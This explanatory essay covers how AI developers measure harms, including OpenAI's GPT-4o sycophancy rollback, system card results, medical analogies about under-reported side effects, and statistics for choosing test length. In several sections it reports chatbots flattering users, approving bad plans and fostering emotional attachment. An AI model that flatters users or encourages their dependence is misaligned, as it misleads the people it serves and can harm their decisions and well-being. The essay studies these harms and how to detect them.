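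The update combined several changes, including better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data, and each had looked beneficial separately. One of them added users' ratings as a further training signal. OpenAI initially assessed that the changes together may have weakened the main training signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. Testing changes one at a time can't rule out this kind of interaction. Ten changes can be combined in 1,013 ways, so testing every combination is rarely feasible, but a company only needs to test the one it plans to release. OpenAI did evaluate the combined model before launch, but again without measuring sycophancy.

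OpenAI then changed its rules so that hallucination (stating falsehoods as facts), deception, unreliability and personality problems could block a launch. It committed to blocking launches on the basis of indirect measurements or qualitative objections, even when an A/B test looks good. It also said it would add sycophancy tests to the approval process, give hands-on testing more weight, and sometimes run an opt-in "alpha" phase in which users try a model before launch and comment on it directly. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, a shorter statement from the week of the rollback, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

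### What developers count now

The list has since grown. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* describes test sets the company added in October 2025 for mental health and for emotional reliance, meaning unhealthy dependence on ChatGPT or attachment to it. (A system card is a developer's report on its tests of a model.) By May 2026 OpenAI was testing for mental health, emotional reliance and self-harm with simulated conversations in which the "user" responds to the model's latest reply. Graders check every reply the model gives in these conversations, but only the last one in OpenAI's standard tests.

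OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (2026) reports that 96.3% of the new model's replies in simulated conversations complied with the policy on emotional reliance, compared with 99.5% for its predecessor. The drop was not statistically significant, and OpenAI saw no increase in undesirable replies when it tried the model on real users. It said it would investigate why the results differed.

These percentages measure the model's replies, not their effects on users. Every reply could follow the policy while a lonely user spends five hours a day talking to the model and has no other company. The card also has no section on sycophancy. OpenAI may well test for it, but an outsider can't tell from the card whether this model passed the kind of test the company promised in 2025.

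Even when a company measures a harm, a bad result may not stop a release. On deliberately difficult prompts, the share of acceptable replies fell from 87% to 70% for gore and from 86% to 81% for sexual content, both statistically significant drops. OpenAI released the model with an extra safeguard against graphic sexual content and tighter limits on both kinds of content for users it believed to be under 18. That may have been reasonable, since most users never send such prompts. For sycophancy in 2025, the company had no measurement to consider.

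Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, also publishes results on sycophancy. It covers sycophancy together with suicide and self-harm in an account of how it protects users' well-being, and it included sycophancy in the alignment assessment of Claude Opus 4.5. Another of its system cards has separate headings for child safety, disordered eating, political bias and election integrity. In July 2026 the company introduced a set of longer test conversations about elections for Claude Opus 5.

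The length of the conversation can change the result. In tests that Anthropic reported in September 2026, Claude Mythos 5.1 gave undesirable answers to single harmful requests somewhat more often than recent Claude models, but it did about as well as its predecessor in longer conversations. For GPT-6 Astra, released the same month, OpenAI drew difficult requests from real use and human red teams, and included cases where the danger lay in the context rather than in an explicit request. A few days after publishing the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI added a warning to the alignment section that an absence of observed failures does not establish that the model is reliable across settings.

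### Asking, and waiting to be told

Medical researchers have studied what happens when nobody asks about a side effect. The best-documented case is the SSRIs, a common class of antidepressants. In the trials before these drugs went on sale, researchers usually asked patients an open question, such as whether they had felt different since starting treatment. Among patients taking the SSRI citalopram, 1.3% of women and 6.1% of men reported decreased sexual desire. Once SSRIs were in wide use, doctors saw sexual side effects much more often.

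Landén, Högberg and Thase (2005), in *Incidence of Sexual Side Effects in Refractory Depression*, put both kinds of question to the same 119 patients. All had been taking citalopram or paroxetine, another SSRI, for depression that had not improved. The researchers first asked the open question, then went through a checklist that included sexual desire and orgasm. Seven patients (6%) mentioned a sexual side effect in answer to the open question, and 49 (41%) did so when asked directly. Among women, the figure rose from 2% to 35%.

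Depression itself can reduce sexual desire, and the study had no untreated group, so 41% is not the rate at which the drugs cause harm. The gap between 6% and 41% does not depend on the cause of the symptoms, because the same people answered both questions.

A larger Spanish study got a similar result. In *Incidence of Sexual Dysfunction Associated With Antidepressant Agents*, Montejo, Llorca and colleagues (2001) used a questionnaire with 1,022 patients whose sexual function had been normal before treatment, and found sexual dysfunction in 59%. The drugs' data sheets listed 2% to 16%. Only about a fifth of the affected patients had brought it up themselves, so a researcher who waited for them to speak would have recorded a rate of about 12%, within the data sheets' range.

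A direct question might put the idea into patients' heads, but if that were the main explanation, the questionnaire should have produced high rates for every antidepressant. It produced 73% for citalopram and 71% for paroxetine, but 8% for nefazodone and one patient in 26 for moclobemide. The comparison isn't perfect, because the researchers did not assign the drugs at random, some of the groups were small, and Bristol-Myers Squibb, which sold nefazodone, funded the symposium where they presented the results. Even so, suggestion alone could hardly account for a difference that large.

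Privacy may matter as well as the wording. Landén and colleagues cite a study of a blood-pressure drug in which 10% of patients volunteered a sexual side effect, 26% reported one in an interview, and 47% reported one on a questionnaire filled in privately. In a study of an older antidepressant, however, questionnaires did no better than waiting for patients to speak. For the newer antidepressant vortioxetine, published rates of sexual side effects range from 0.9% to 45% depending on how researchers did the study, according to *Switching to Vortioxetine in Patients with Poorly Tolerated Antidepressant-Related Sexual Dysfunction*.

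The pattern extends beyond sexual side effects. Cochrane's *Questioning clinical trial participants about their health*, a review of 33 studies, found that more specific questions generally bring more side effects to light. Where the reviewers could calculate a ratio, open questions identified 12% to 64% as many affected people as checklists did. Open questions still have an advantage, since patients in six of the studies tended to use them to report the effects that bothered them most. But in two others, some quite severe effects emerged only in an interview. The reviewers suggest using both methods. Landén and colleagues would ask the open question first and leave the detailed interview until the last visit, so that it can't influence what patients volunteer.

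The number of volunteered reports can also change while the drug stays the same. *Frequency of Sexual Dysfunction in Patients Treated with Desvenlafaxine* reports that, in studies using the same questionnaire, the share of affected patients who had raised the problem themselves grew from 14% in 1997 to 20% in 2001 and 44% in 2019. It suggests that greater public and medical awareness explains the increase. Someone who tracked only complaints would have seen them roughly triple even if the side effect had not become more common.

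Thumbs-down buttons and complaint forms collect only what users choose to report. A user whom a chatbot flatters into a bad decision has a pleasant conversation and no reason to press the button. To find this harm, a company would have to ask about it, for example by contacting a random sample of users a week later and asking whether they acted on the chatbot's advice, how that turned out, and whether the chatbot raised any objection.

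### What the existing tests cover

Rismani, Shelby and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring What Matters*, searched computing research for ways to measure whether an AI system meets ethical principles. They found 791 measures in 257 papers. About 90% of the measures dealt with four of the eleven principles in the search: fairness, transparency, privacy and trust. Fairness alone accounted for 46%. Measures of dignity, solidarity and responsibility were rare, and the researchers found none for technology-facilitated violence or for broad cultural and political harms.

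Of the measures Rismani and colleagues reviewed, 57% applied to the model, 43% to its output, and only a quarter to how people interact with that output, with some measures counted in more than one group. One measure, the HONEST score, is the proportion of a model's completions that contain offensive language, which gives little indication of how they affect readers. Rismani and colleagues found no case in which researchers had traced a measurement of a single component to a harm that users later experienced. Only 27% of the measures came with an explicit criterion for interpreting the result, and few of the papers presenting those measures discussed what threshold would be appropriate. A team using a measure without such a criterion would have to decide for itself what score was bad enough to delay a release.

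The main search covered papers up to August 2023, before most of the work on chatbots. It also counted the measures that researchers had proposed, which may differ from those that companies use. The figures are therefore better evidence of what academics focused on than of what developers test today.

Safety benchmarks for language models mostly grade single answers, which reflects a similar bias towards what is easy to score. Tests with longer conversations often imitate an attacker, as OpenAI's simulated users partly do, so they can miss what happens to a well-meaning person who talks to a chatbot every evening for months.

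The choice of which user to test for also matters. Williams and Scurrell (2026) argue in *The Watchtower Imperative* that developers test for a cognitively typical adult and then release the system to everybody. They divide life into six stages and list five things that vary between them: how well people understand what the system is, how easily they can stop using it, whether they are still learning the skill they hand over to it, how much damage their decisions can do, and how likely the system is to replace human company. Four of the five are a particular concern for people over 65, the most of any stage. Several codes cover children, but there are hardly any protective rules or tests for older people.

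Red teams are mostly adult technical staff, who test for the failures they think of. Williams and Scurrell point out that a message a security researcher recognises as manipulation may look like friendly conversation to a child. In one of their cases, a voice assistant told a ten-year-old in 2021 to touch a coin to a live plug. Most adults would have ignored the instruction, so a tester who rated its danger to an adult might have scored it as a silly answer.

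The argument fits some of the other incidents less well. In one, a finance employee transferred $25 million after a video call with deepfaked colleagues, and that victim was presumably the kind of adult developers have in mind. The five factors are also a proposal drawn from selected incidents, some of them still only allegations in lawsuits, so they can help identify where to look for harms, but not estimate how common each one is.

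### Ways to widen the list

Structured hazard analysis starts from a harm and works back to something testers can measure. Rismani and colleagues borrow the steps from system-safety engineering. An attribute is an observable property of the system, and a criterion sets the range of values that counts as safe. When the attribute leaves that range, the system is in a hazardous condition, which may or may not cause harm.

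In the case of sycophancy, for example, the harm might be that someone stops taking a prescribed medicine after a chatbot praises the idea. The hazard is that the model approves of plans because the user favours them, so the attribute to measure is how much its approval depends on whose plan it is. Testers could write 500 bad plans and present each one twice, once as the user's and once as a stranger's. If the model approved 15% of the plans when they were presented as the user's and 4% when they were presented as a stranger's, it would fail a criterion that allowed a gap of two percentage points. OpenAI could have run such a test before April 2025, because it had already named the harm in its Model Spec.

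Hazard analysis can also find harms that arise when every part works as intended. In the hospital dictation example, the danger came from a busy doctor signing the note without reading it. An analyst would trace the path from the doctor's speech to the patient's dose and ask, at each step, what happens if a check is missing, wrong, late or cut short. These are roughly the questions in STPA (System-Theoretic Process Analysis), a method safety engineers use. She would then want to know how many wrong doses remain in signed notes, which can't be measured by testing the tool alone. The weakness of hazard analysis is that analysts can trace only the paths they think of.

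Open-ended reports can reveal problems the analysts didn't think of. A company can ask testers what bothered them before showing them a checklist, as Landén and colleagues recommend for patients. It can also keep the original wording of the answers, because if it immediately converts them into scores, a remark that the model seems too eager to please may be recorded as four out of five for friendliness.

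Who gives the reports also matters. If a harm affects only 2% of users, a random panel of 50 people has about a 36% chance of including none of them. Recruiting 50 people from the affected group avoids this problem. Where that would be unsafe, as with young children, teachers and carers can review the conversations instead. An opt-in alpha phase can't replace targeted recruitment, because the volunteers are likely to be keen, experienced users.

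Objections from expert testers are useful only if they can affect the decision. A company can ask testers for a written judgement before they see the A/B results, and require whoever approves the release to answer each objection. As with a red team, the weight an objection deserves depends on how often the same testers object to good updates as well as bad ones. OpenAI's account doesn't include a record of this for its testers, so outsiders can't tell how strong the warning was in April 2025. To start such a record, the company would only have to note each objection and check a few months later whether it had been right.

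A company can look for patterns in real conversations without choosing the categories first. One common method represents each conversation as a list of numbers, so that conversations with similar content have similar numbers. A program groups conversations whose numbers are similar, a language model writes a short description of each group, and a person reads the descriptions and a few examples. This can reveal uses that nobody planned for. OpenAI said one of its biggest lessons from the GPT-4o episode was how many people had begun to ask ChatGPT for deeply personal advice, and grouping conversations by topic could have revealed that.

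Grouping by topic would be much worse at finding sycophancy itself, which can turn up in conversations about poetry, tax or divorce. To find it, the company would have to group them by what the model does, such as praising, correcting or refusing. Rare harms may also go unnoticed in large groups, and reading people's conversations intrudes on their privacy even when the company has removed their names.

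### Estimating how much is still missing

A company that has collected incident reports can estimate how many of the next ones will describe something new. The Good-Turing estimate, named after the mathematicians I. J. Good and Alan Turing, uses the number of kinds of incident that have appeared exactly once. Suppose a company has sorted 200 reports by kind, and 14 of them are the only one of their kind. The estimate is

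14 / 200 = 7%

so about 7% of further reports should be of a kind that the company has not yet seen.

This is because a report picked at random from the 200 has a 7% chance of being one of the 14, the only ones whose kind does not appear among the other 199. The next report is in nearly the same position, except that the company compares it with 200 reports instead of 199.

The algebra gives the same answer. Let pᵢ be the chance that any one report is of kind i. The expected number of kinds that appear exactly once in n reports is the sum, over all kinds, of n × pᵢ × (1 − pᵢ)ⁿ⁻¹. Dividing by n leaves the sum of pᵢ × (1 − pᵢ)ⁿ⁻¹, which is exactly the chance that the nth report is of a kind absent from the n − 1 before it.

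With 200 reports, the estimate is rough. If eight other kinds of problem appeared exactly twice, a standard approximation gives a 95% interval from about 2% to 12%. The 7% is a share of reports, not of kinds, so it could be one fairly common problem that the company happened to miss or fifty rare ones. The calculation also doesn't account for severity.

The estimate depends on how finely the company sorts its reports. A team that puts flattery, false agreement and encouragement of rash plans under one heading will have fewer kinds of problem that were reported only once than a team that separates them, and so a lower estimate from the same reports. The team should therefore set its sorting rules before it starts counting. The estimate also assumes that the reports are independent and that the mix of incidents stays the same. If a news story prompts 100 more people to report a problem that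 is already on the list, the estimate falls from 7% to 4.7%, even though the company has learned nothing about the problems it is missing.

The estimate covers only harms that the reporting channel can register. If people never report a certain harm, its pᵢ among the reports is zero, so it adds nothing to the sum, however many people it hurts. If patients had volunteered thousands of reports of headaches and upset stomachs but never of a sexual problem, the number of side effects reported only once might have fallen to zero, and the estimate to 0%, while a very common side effect was still missing from the list.

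*Post-SSRI sexual dysfunction* (Healy and Mangin, 2024) describes why sexual problems that continue after a patient stops taking the drug can go unreported. Patients are embarrassed to raise the problem, health professionals may respond in ways that make it harder to discuss, and many patients don't connect it with a medicine they no longer take. People affected by AI systems can be in the same position. For example, a job applicant may not know that an algorithm rejected her, so she wouldn't know to report it.

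Some harms may reduce the number of errors people report. In *The Safety Failures We Are Not Instrumenting*, Kasneci and Kasneci (2026) argue that the most serious failures of AI systems often weaken people's ability to notice and correct mistakes. For example, people who have had many good answers from a system may stop checking it, and so report fewer errors even if it makes just as many. They offer this as a perspective and don't estimate how common it is, but it gives companies a reason not to assume that fewer complaints mean fewer errors.

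The best check is a second way of finding harms that doesn't depend on people coming forward. Suppose a company questions 300 randomly chosen users in detail and none describes a harm missing from its list. By the rule of three, the company can be about 95% confident that fewer than about 1% of its users have an unlisted harm that such questioning would reveal. This result doesn't cover harms that users can't recognise, or harms to other people.

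### When to stop looking

An obvious objection to an open list is that somebody can always think of another harm, and a company that had to test for every one would never release anything. Long lists also take time and work. Cochrane's reviewers note that patients may not have time to answer a very long checklist, and someone has to write, run and maintain every extra test of an AI system.

Long lists produce false alarms as well. If a company compares a new model with the old one in 20 independent harm categories, and each comparison has a 5% chance of showing a difference where none exists, the chance of at least one false alarm is 64%. With 100 categories, it is over 99%. The usual correction divides the 5% by the number of categories. With 100 categories, each comparison then needs about 2.4 times as many trials to detect a real change as reliably as before. If every category also needs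 its own prompts, the programme takes about 240 times as many trials as a test for a single harm. Scoring the same conversations for many harms at once reduces that total considerably.

So a company needs a rule for when to stop, and should choose it before seeing the results. One option is to stop when the Good-Turing estimate falls below a set level. In the example above, if the number of one-off kinds stayed at 14, reaching 1% would take 1,400 reports. At 20 minutes to read and sort each report, that is about 470 hours of work, compared with 67 for the first 200. A developer with hundreds of millions of users can easily do this work, but a small firm may not be able to, and may not even receive 1,400 reports.

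Another option is to set a fixed budget for open-ended searching, such as a tenth of all testing time. This is simple to plan, but the search ends on schedule even if testers are still finding something new every day. A company can combine the two by setting a budget and extending it whenever the last 50 reports include a new kind of serious harm.

The company also needs a rule for which discoveries become permanent tests. It might add a test once two unrelated people have reported the same kind of harm, or after a single report if the harm could kill someone. It can retire tests that no longer distinguish one model from another, or replace them with harder ones, as OpenAI did when its models were getting nearly perfect scores on its standard questions about disallowed content. Retiring a test is risky because a later update can bring back a fault that earlier models had stopped showing.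 Running a small sample of the old questions on each new model would catch the larger regressions.

Severity should affect all of these rules. For minor annoyances, a company can wait for reports and add tests as they arrive. But a harm that would be a disaster the first time it happened belongs on the test list as soon as hazard analysis suggests it, even if nobody has reported it. For everything else, a company that stops searching at 1% should expect about one report in a hundred to describe something it has no test for, so it will need somebody to read the reports.

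## How long to test when harm builds up with repeated use

Testers can look for the right harm and still miss it if they stop too early. How much they can learn from a short test about months of daily use depends partly on latency (how long the harm takes to appear) and partly on how the risk changes with continued use.

If a harm never appears before the sixth month, a one-month test will miss it however many people take part. Usually the delay before harm appears varies from person to person, so a short test with very many users can catch a few early cases. Suppose a chatbot will harm 2% of its users within a year, and one in 200 of those cases appears in the first month. A one-month test would then find harm in about one in 10,000 users. By the rule of three, the company would need about 30,000 users for a 95% chance of seeing at least one case, compared with about 150 in a year-long test.

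### Three patterns of risk

The simplest pattern is a constant risk, as the rule of three assumes. With a chance p of harm per use, the chance of at least one harm in n uses is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If each use independently has a one in 1,000 chance of causing harm, the chance of at least one harm is 0.1% for a single use, 9.5% for 100 uses and 31% for someone who uses the system once a day for a year. The total risk to a regular user is high, but the company doesn't need a long test to discover it. Testing a thousand people once each gives about as much information about the per-use risk as testing ten people a hundred times each, and the company can have the result in a day.

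That shortcut fails when the risk rises with exposure. A chatbot that gives medical advice might follow this pattern if users check its answers less as they come to trust it. Each use now has its own probability, and the formula becomes

1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ)

Suppose the risk of harm is one in 100,000 on the first use, two in 100,000 on the second, and so on. After 30 daily uses, about 0.46% of users have come to harm. From this result, a tester who assumes a constant risk would forecast 5.5% after a year of daily use, but the true figure is 49%. Testing more people for 30 days would measure the 0.46% more precisely but would not correct the forecast.

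In the third pattern, the effect fades. For example, people get used to a confusing menu, so a short test overstates the trouble it causes. A short test can also overstate a benefit if users like a feature mainly because it is new.

But a falling harm rate in a group does not show that anyone's risk has fallen. In a hypothetical group, one user in ten has a 20% chance of harm each week, the other nine have none, and anyone the system harms stops using it. The weekly rate among the remaining users starts at 2% and is below 0.9% by the fifth week, but the vulnerable users who remain still face a 20% chance of harm each week.

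### Why a longer test needs fewer people

Some harms are gradual changes, which testers can't count one by one. To detect a slow decline in well-being, researchers can randomly assign people to two groups, or arms, only one of which uses the chatbot, and compare the average scores. They express the difference in standard deviations, a measure of how widely scores vary from person to person. For a difference of d standard deviations, each arm needs about

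n = 16/d²

people. The 16 reflects two conventional choices, a 5% chance of a false alarm and an 80% chance of detecting a real difference. On the bell curve these correspond to 1.96 and 0.84 standard errors. Adding the two, squaring the sum and doubling it (because both arms contribute random error) gives 15.7.

Suppose regular use lowers average well-being by 0.02 standard deviations a week, in a straight line.

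| Length of test | Total drift, in standard deviations | People per arm | Weeks of participation per arm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 week | 0.02 | 40,000 | 40,000 |
| 4 weeks | 0.08 | 2,500 | 10,000 |
| 12 weeks | 0.24 | 278 | about 3,300 |
| 1 year | 1.04 | 15 | about 800 |

A test four times as long needs a sixteenth of the people, because the effect grows while the differences between people stay the same. It also takes less of the participants' time in total. Researchers can reduce the number of people further by measuring well-being at the start as well as the end. If the two scores have a correlation of 0.7, adjusting for the first roughly halves the number needed.

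A drift of one standard deviation would leave the average user worse off than about 85% of people were at the start, and somebody would probably notice that without a trial. In the first week, the same drift is far too small for anyone to notice, and a test with 1,000 people would almost certainly miss it too.

The weakest part of the example is the assumption that the drift is the same every week. If the weekly drift shrinks by 10% every week as people adjust, the total after a year is 0.2 standard deviations. If it grows by 2% every week, the total is 1.8. After four weeks, the totals are 0.069 if the drift shrinks, 0.080 if it stays constant and 0.082 if it grows. A trial with 2,500 people per arm has a margin of error of about 0.055, so it could detect the drift but couldn't distinguish the three cases.

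### A month of conversations compared with one

The best evidence on how a chatbot's effects change over several weeks comes from two linked experiments by researchers at the University of Oxford and the UK AI Security Institute. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) examines the effects of talking repeatedly to a model that behaves as if it wants a relationship with the user.

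They controlled the model's manner with a steering vector, a list of numbers that pushes a model's internal activity in a chosen direction. Adding the vector to Llama-3.1-70B made the model warm, humorous and more inclined to claim feelings and experiences of its own. Subtracting it made the model cold and formal. The researchers created five doses by adding a full or half copy of the vector, subtracting a full or half copy, or leaving it out. They used the vector instead of written instructions, which are easier to apply, because a user can talk a model out of instructions. When simulated users asked for a different manner, models given written instructions shifted by about four points on a ten-point scale, while the steered model shifted by less than a quarter of a point. The warmer versions were also more sycophantic, so the doses did not perfectly isolate the intended change in manner.

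In the main experiment, 2,028 British adults signed up to talk to one version of the model for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. In the other experiment, 1,506 people had one conversation and answered more questions roughly a month later. Within each experiment, participants were randomly assigned a dose, a topic (personal matters or UK policy), and a model that either did or did not remember earlier conversations.

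At first, participants rated the relationship-seeking versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth session the gap was 4 points, because ratings of the relationship-seeking versions had fallen slightly and ratings of the cold ones had risen at about the same rate.

Attachment, by contrast, increased. Kirk and colleagues measured separation distress by asking people each week how sad they felt that their conversations were over. Distress averaged 6 points higher with the relationship-seeking versions, and it rose by about 2 points a week in all groups, slightly faster with the warmer versions. Over the same weeks, people came to feel less understood by the model. About 23% of participants came to want the model more while liking it less. The researchers estimate that one extra person shows this pattern for every 23 who use a relationship-seeking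 version instead of a cold one.

Most of the rise in distress came in the last week, when participants were about to lose access. This makes it hard to tell whether distress would have kept growing in a longer study or whether the coming loss of access caused most of the increase.

Relationship-seeking AI had no discernible effect on psychosocial health, measured with standard scales for depression, anxiety, loneliness, social connection and general well-being. The estimated difference in emotional health was zero, with a 95% interval from 0.05 standard deviations worse to 0.05 better. This rules out a large effect within a month but not over a year, because a loss of 0.05 a month that continued at the same rate would add up to about 0.65 standard deviations. Both groups used AI, so the results don't show how either would compare with using none.

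People who discussed personal matters ended the month with slightly lower emotional health than people who discussed policy, a difference of 0.06 standard deviations. They were no worse off than people who had talked to the model only once, whereas the policy group was better off. Kirk and colleagues suggest that the emotional conversations may have taken the place of something more useful without doing direct harm.

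The single-conversation experiment missed effects that appeared with repeated use. A month after one conversation, how relationship-seeking the model was made no significant difference to people's interest in AI companionship or their belief that AI is conscious. After four weeks of daily conversations, the relationship-seeking versions had raised interest in companionship by about 6 points and belief in AI consciousness by about 5. The odds that participants chose to spend extra time saying goodbye to the model were twice as high after a month of conversations as after one, and only in the longer experiment did that choice depend on how relationship-seeking the model was. A company that chose between versions on first-session ratings would have measured the warm model's appeal when it was highest.

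The comparison between the two experiments is weaker than the comparisons within each one, because the researchers didn't randomly assign people to one experiment or the other. The timing of the questions on companionship and consciousness also differed. The single-conversation group answered them a month after last using the model, while the other group answered them right after its final session. Some of the apparent effect of repetition could therefore come from having just had a conversation.

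Dropout was low. Of the 1,996 people who had at least one conversation, 1,820 finished, and no version lost noticeably more people than another. But even modest dropout can matter when the effect is small. If 5% of a chatbot group leaves, and those people are on average 1.6 standard deviations below the rest of the group, their leaving raises the group's average by about 0.08 standard deviations, enough to cancel the whole four-week drift in the example above.

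### What dropout and self-selection do to other studies

*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports a four-week experiment in which 981 people exchanged more than 300,000 messages with a chatbot. Researchers from MIT and OpenAI randomly varied whether people used text, a neutral voice or an engaging voice, and whether the conversations were personal, impersonal or open-ended. Neither the mode nor the type of conversation significantly affected loneliness, time with other people, emotional dependence or problematic use. People who chose to use the chatbot more had consistently worse outcomes, whichever group they were in.

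The second finding is more alarming, but the random assignment doesn't support it, because participants chose how much to use the chatbot. A lonely week might lead someone to use it more. The bias could also run the other way. If people cut down when a chatbot makes them feel worse, the heaviest users will be the ones it suits, and the figures will understate the harm. To separate these possibilities, researchers would have to assign the amount of use at random, for instance by giving some people a daily limit.

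A smaller trial, *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (Guingrich and Graziano, 2025), did compare a chatbot with another activity. It assigned 183 people to either talk to Replika, a companion chatbot, or play word games for at least ten minutes a day over 21 days. It found no significant effect on social health, loneliness or relationships. With about 78 people per arm at the end, the trial had an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 0.45 standard deviations. It would have needed more than 4,000 people per arm to detect three weeks of the drift in the example.

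One result depended on when it was measured. On days 7 and 14, the Replika group reported a stronger wish for company and support than the word-game group, by nearly half a point on a five-point scale. By day 21 the difference had disappeared, so if the trial had ended after two weeks, the researchers would have reported an effect that was absent a week later. The effect may have been real and then faded, or the difference may have been due to chance, since the researchers compared several measures at several times.

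Guingrich and Graziano analysed only the 155 people who completed the study. The chatbot group lost 12 people and the control group lost 16, but people may have left for different reasons, such as boredom with the word games or upsetting conversations with Replika. The researchers also paid bonuses for taking part on more days and warned people that they might have to leave if they took part on fewer than four days a week. That kept use high and made the trial less like ordinary life, in which an unhappy user can simply stop.

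The longest of these studies, *Living with AI Companions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), surveyed 1,182 users of Character.AI, a service where people talk to invented characters, and surveyed 439 of them again an average of 12 months later. People who used the chatbots heavily at the first survey tended to do so at the second, when heavier use was associated with lower well-being and less time with other people in person. Each additional standard deviation of use at the first survey was associated, through continued heavy use, with later well-being that was an estimated 0.03 or so standard deviations lower, which is a small difference.

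Because these people chose to use Character.AI themselves, a year of follow-up does not establish cause and effect. The researchers asked about time spent with other people only in the second survey, so their data can't show whether that time had fallen. Someone might also turn to a chatbot because they have few friends nearby.

Participants were already self-selected before the first survey. They had to have used the service for more than a month and talked to at least three characters, and about half had used it for over a year. Anyone who found the service upsetting and left in the first few weeks could not take part. The baseline scores would already include any harm that appears early and then levels off.

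By the second survey, 63% of the participants were missing. Many had left the platform where the researchers recruited them, but the losses weren't random. Heavier users and people with higher well-being were less likely to return. The remaining data would exaggerate the link between use and unhappiness if the missing people were mostly contented heavy users, and understate it if they included heavy users whose lives had got worse during the year. Zhang and colleagues applied a standard statistical correction, but it uses only data from the first survey to estimate each person's chance of returning, so it can't account for anything that happened to people afterwards.

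None of these studies settles whether months of chatbot use harm the average user. The randomised experiments lasted three or four weeks, and the year-long study did not randomly assign participants.

### Trajectory neglect

Li, Jiang and Liu (2026), in *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks*, use the term "trajectory neglect" for underestimating harms that depend on a history of use because safety work gives priority to vivid catastrophes, single outputs or identifiable incidents. Their example is a user who keeps asking an assistant whether a disagreement proves that other people can't be trusted. Each reply might be sympathetic, plausible and within the rules, but after 50 of them the user may find it harder to consider any other explanation, and the user and the assistant may have been reinforcing each other's beliefs.

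They give several reasons why harms that build up with repeated use get less attention. A dangerous answer leaves a record that a reviewer can inspect, but a gradual loss of confidence in one's own judgement leaves no comparable record. The cause of the change is also hard to identify. If someone becomes more isolated while using an assistant, the assistant may have contributed, or the person may have turned to it because they were isolated. Researchers also have to decide which outcome to follow, for how long and against what baseline before they can measure anything.

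Li and colleagues warn developers against concluding that a system is safe for sustained use because none of the sampled replies was unacceptable. Developers can make the same error even when they test long conversations, if graders mark only the last answer. Simulated users, like those OpenAI now uses, can show whether a model becomes more certain or more flattering as a conversation goes on, but not whether a person becomes dependent on the model.

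But Li and colleagues also say that repeated use is not in itself a harm. Repetition helps people learn, and they cite research in which AI companions temporarily reduced loneliness after each use over a week. Advice is supposed to change what people believe and do, so a change in a user is evidence of harm only once someone has named a bad outcome and connected it with the AI. They cite one experiment that did name such outcomes, in which three weeks of conversations with a sycophantic AI affected how people sought advice and how satisfied they were with real social contact.

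Without this caution, critics could accuse any trial of trajectory neglect, however long it lasted, by saying that the harm takes longer. Li and colleagues would match the amount of evidence to the product, requiring less for a tool used for an isolated task than for a persistent personal adviser. Anyone predicting a slow harm could also help by saying roughly how large it should be after, say, three months, so that a trial could prove them wrong.

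### When rofecoxib's risk began

The painkiller rofecoxib, which Merck sold as Vioxx, is a famous case of a harm that turned up late. In a trial of whether it could also prevent bowel polyps, 1,287 patients took it daily and 1,299 took a placebo, for a planned three years. *Cardiovascular events associated with rofecoxib in a colorectal adenoma chemoprevention trial* (Bresalier, Sandler and colleagues, 2005) reported that 46 patients on the drug had a heart attack, stroke or other event involving a blood clot, compared with 26 on placebo. That was 1.50 events per 100 patients a year against 0.78, or nearly double the risk. Merck had withdrawn the drug in September 2004 because of this trial.

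According to the report, the extra risk became apparent only after 18 months, and the two groups had similar rates until then. If that was right, people who had taken the drug for a few weeks faced little extra risk. In 2006 the journal corrected the article, acknowledging a misstatement about the statistical test behind that claim. Physician's First Watch (2006) reported that, according to the journal's statistical consultant, the data did not show that a shorter course was safe. Merck maintained that the extra risk became apparent only after 18 months.

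Part of the difficulty was the small number of events. In 18 months, 1,300 patients would have about 15 events at the placebo rate and about 29 at the rofecoxib rate. Even if the drug had doubled the risk from the first day, a trial of this size would have had only about an even chance of finding a statistically significant difference by 18 months. The similar early rates were therefore only weak evidence that the harm was delayed.

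Dropout made the early figures even less reliable. The news service HealthDay reported that 32% of patients on rofecoxib and 25% of those on placebo had stopped treatment early because of side effects, and that the consultant, Stephen Lagakos, thought this might have biased the estimates. The researchers had originally followed patients only until 14 days after their last dose, so they would not have counted a heart attack that happened a month after a patient quit the drug because they felt unwell. In the same report, the cardiologist Steven Nissen argued that newly released data showed the two groups diverging within four to six months.

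After the trial stopped, the researchers tried to follow all participants for at least another year, whether or not they had finished the treatment. The final analysis, *Cardiovascular events associated with rofecoxib* (2008), included this extended follow-up for 84% of participants and counted 59 serious events in the rofecoxib group and 34 in the placebo group. The ratio between the groups did not change substantially over time, which is consistent with a risk that began early and lasted for a year after treatment. However, according to the medical news site MDedge, John Baron, who led the analysis, warned that the numbers were too small for detailed conclusions about when the risk began and ended.

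So the harm may have started well before it was detected. A later study of British medical records, *Early Identification of Cardiovascular Adverse Events Associated With Rofecoxib*, found a similar pattern. Using records up to the second year after the drug's launch, it estimated that current users had a 48% higher risk than past users, but the difference was not statistically significant. When the third year was added, the estimate was 46% and significant. The estimate had barely changed, but its margin of error had shrunk. When a chatbot study finds harm at six months but not at four weeks, its researchers should check whether the effect grew or their estimate just became more precise.

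### Choosing a length, and what to do with early markers

ICH, the body that sets common standards for testing medicines, has a guideline on long-term exposure. ICH considers 300 to 600 patients usually enough to show whether the more frequent side effects become more or less common over time. It also asks for at least 100 patients to be treated for a year, because some serious harms may appear only after six months. If none of those 100 patients has a particular side effect, its true rate could still be as high as 3%, by the rule of three. At the rates in the rofecoxib trial, 100 patients would have had one or two events in a year on the drug and about one on placebo, so a trial of that size would have been useless for detecting this harm.

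An AI company can choose the test length better by starting from the smallest long-term effect it would act on. Suppose it would change the product to prevent a loss of 0.2 standard deviations in well-being over a year. If the loss builds up at a constant rate, a 12-week test needs about 7,500 people per arm and a 26-week test needs about 1,600. A large developer can run either test. If the suspected harm depends on something slower, such as a pupil never learning to plan an essay, the test has to last at least as long as that learning normally takes.

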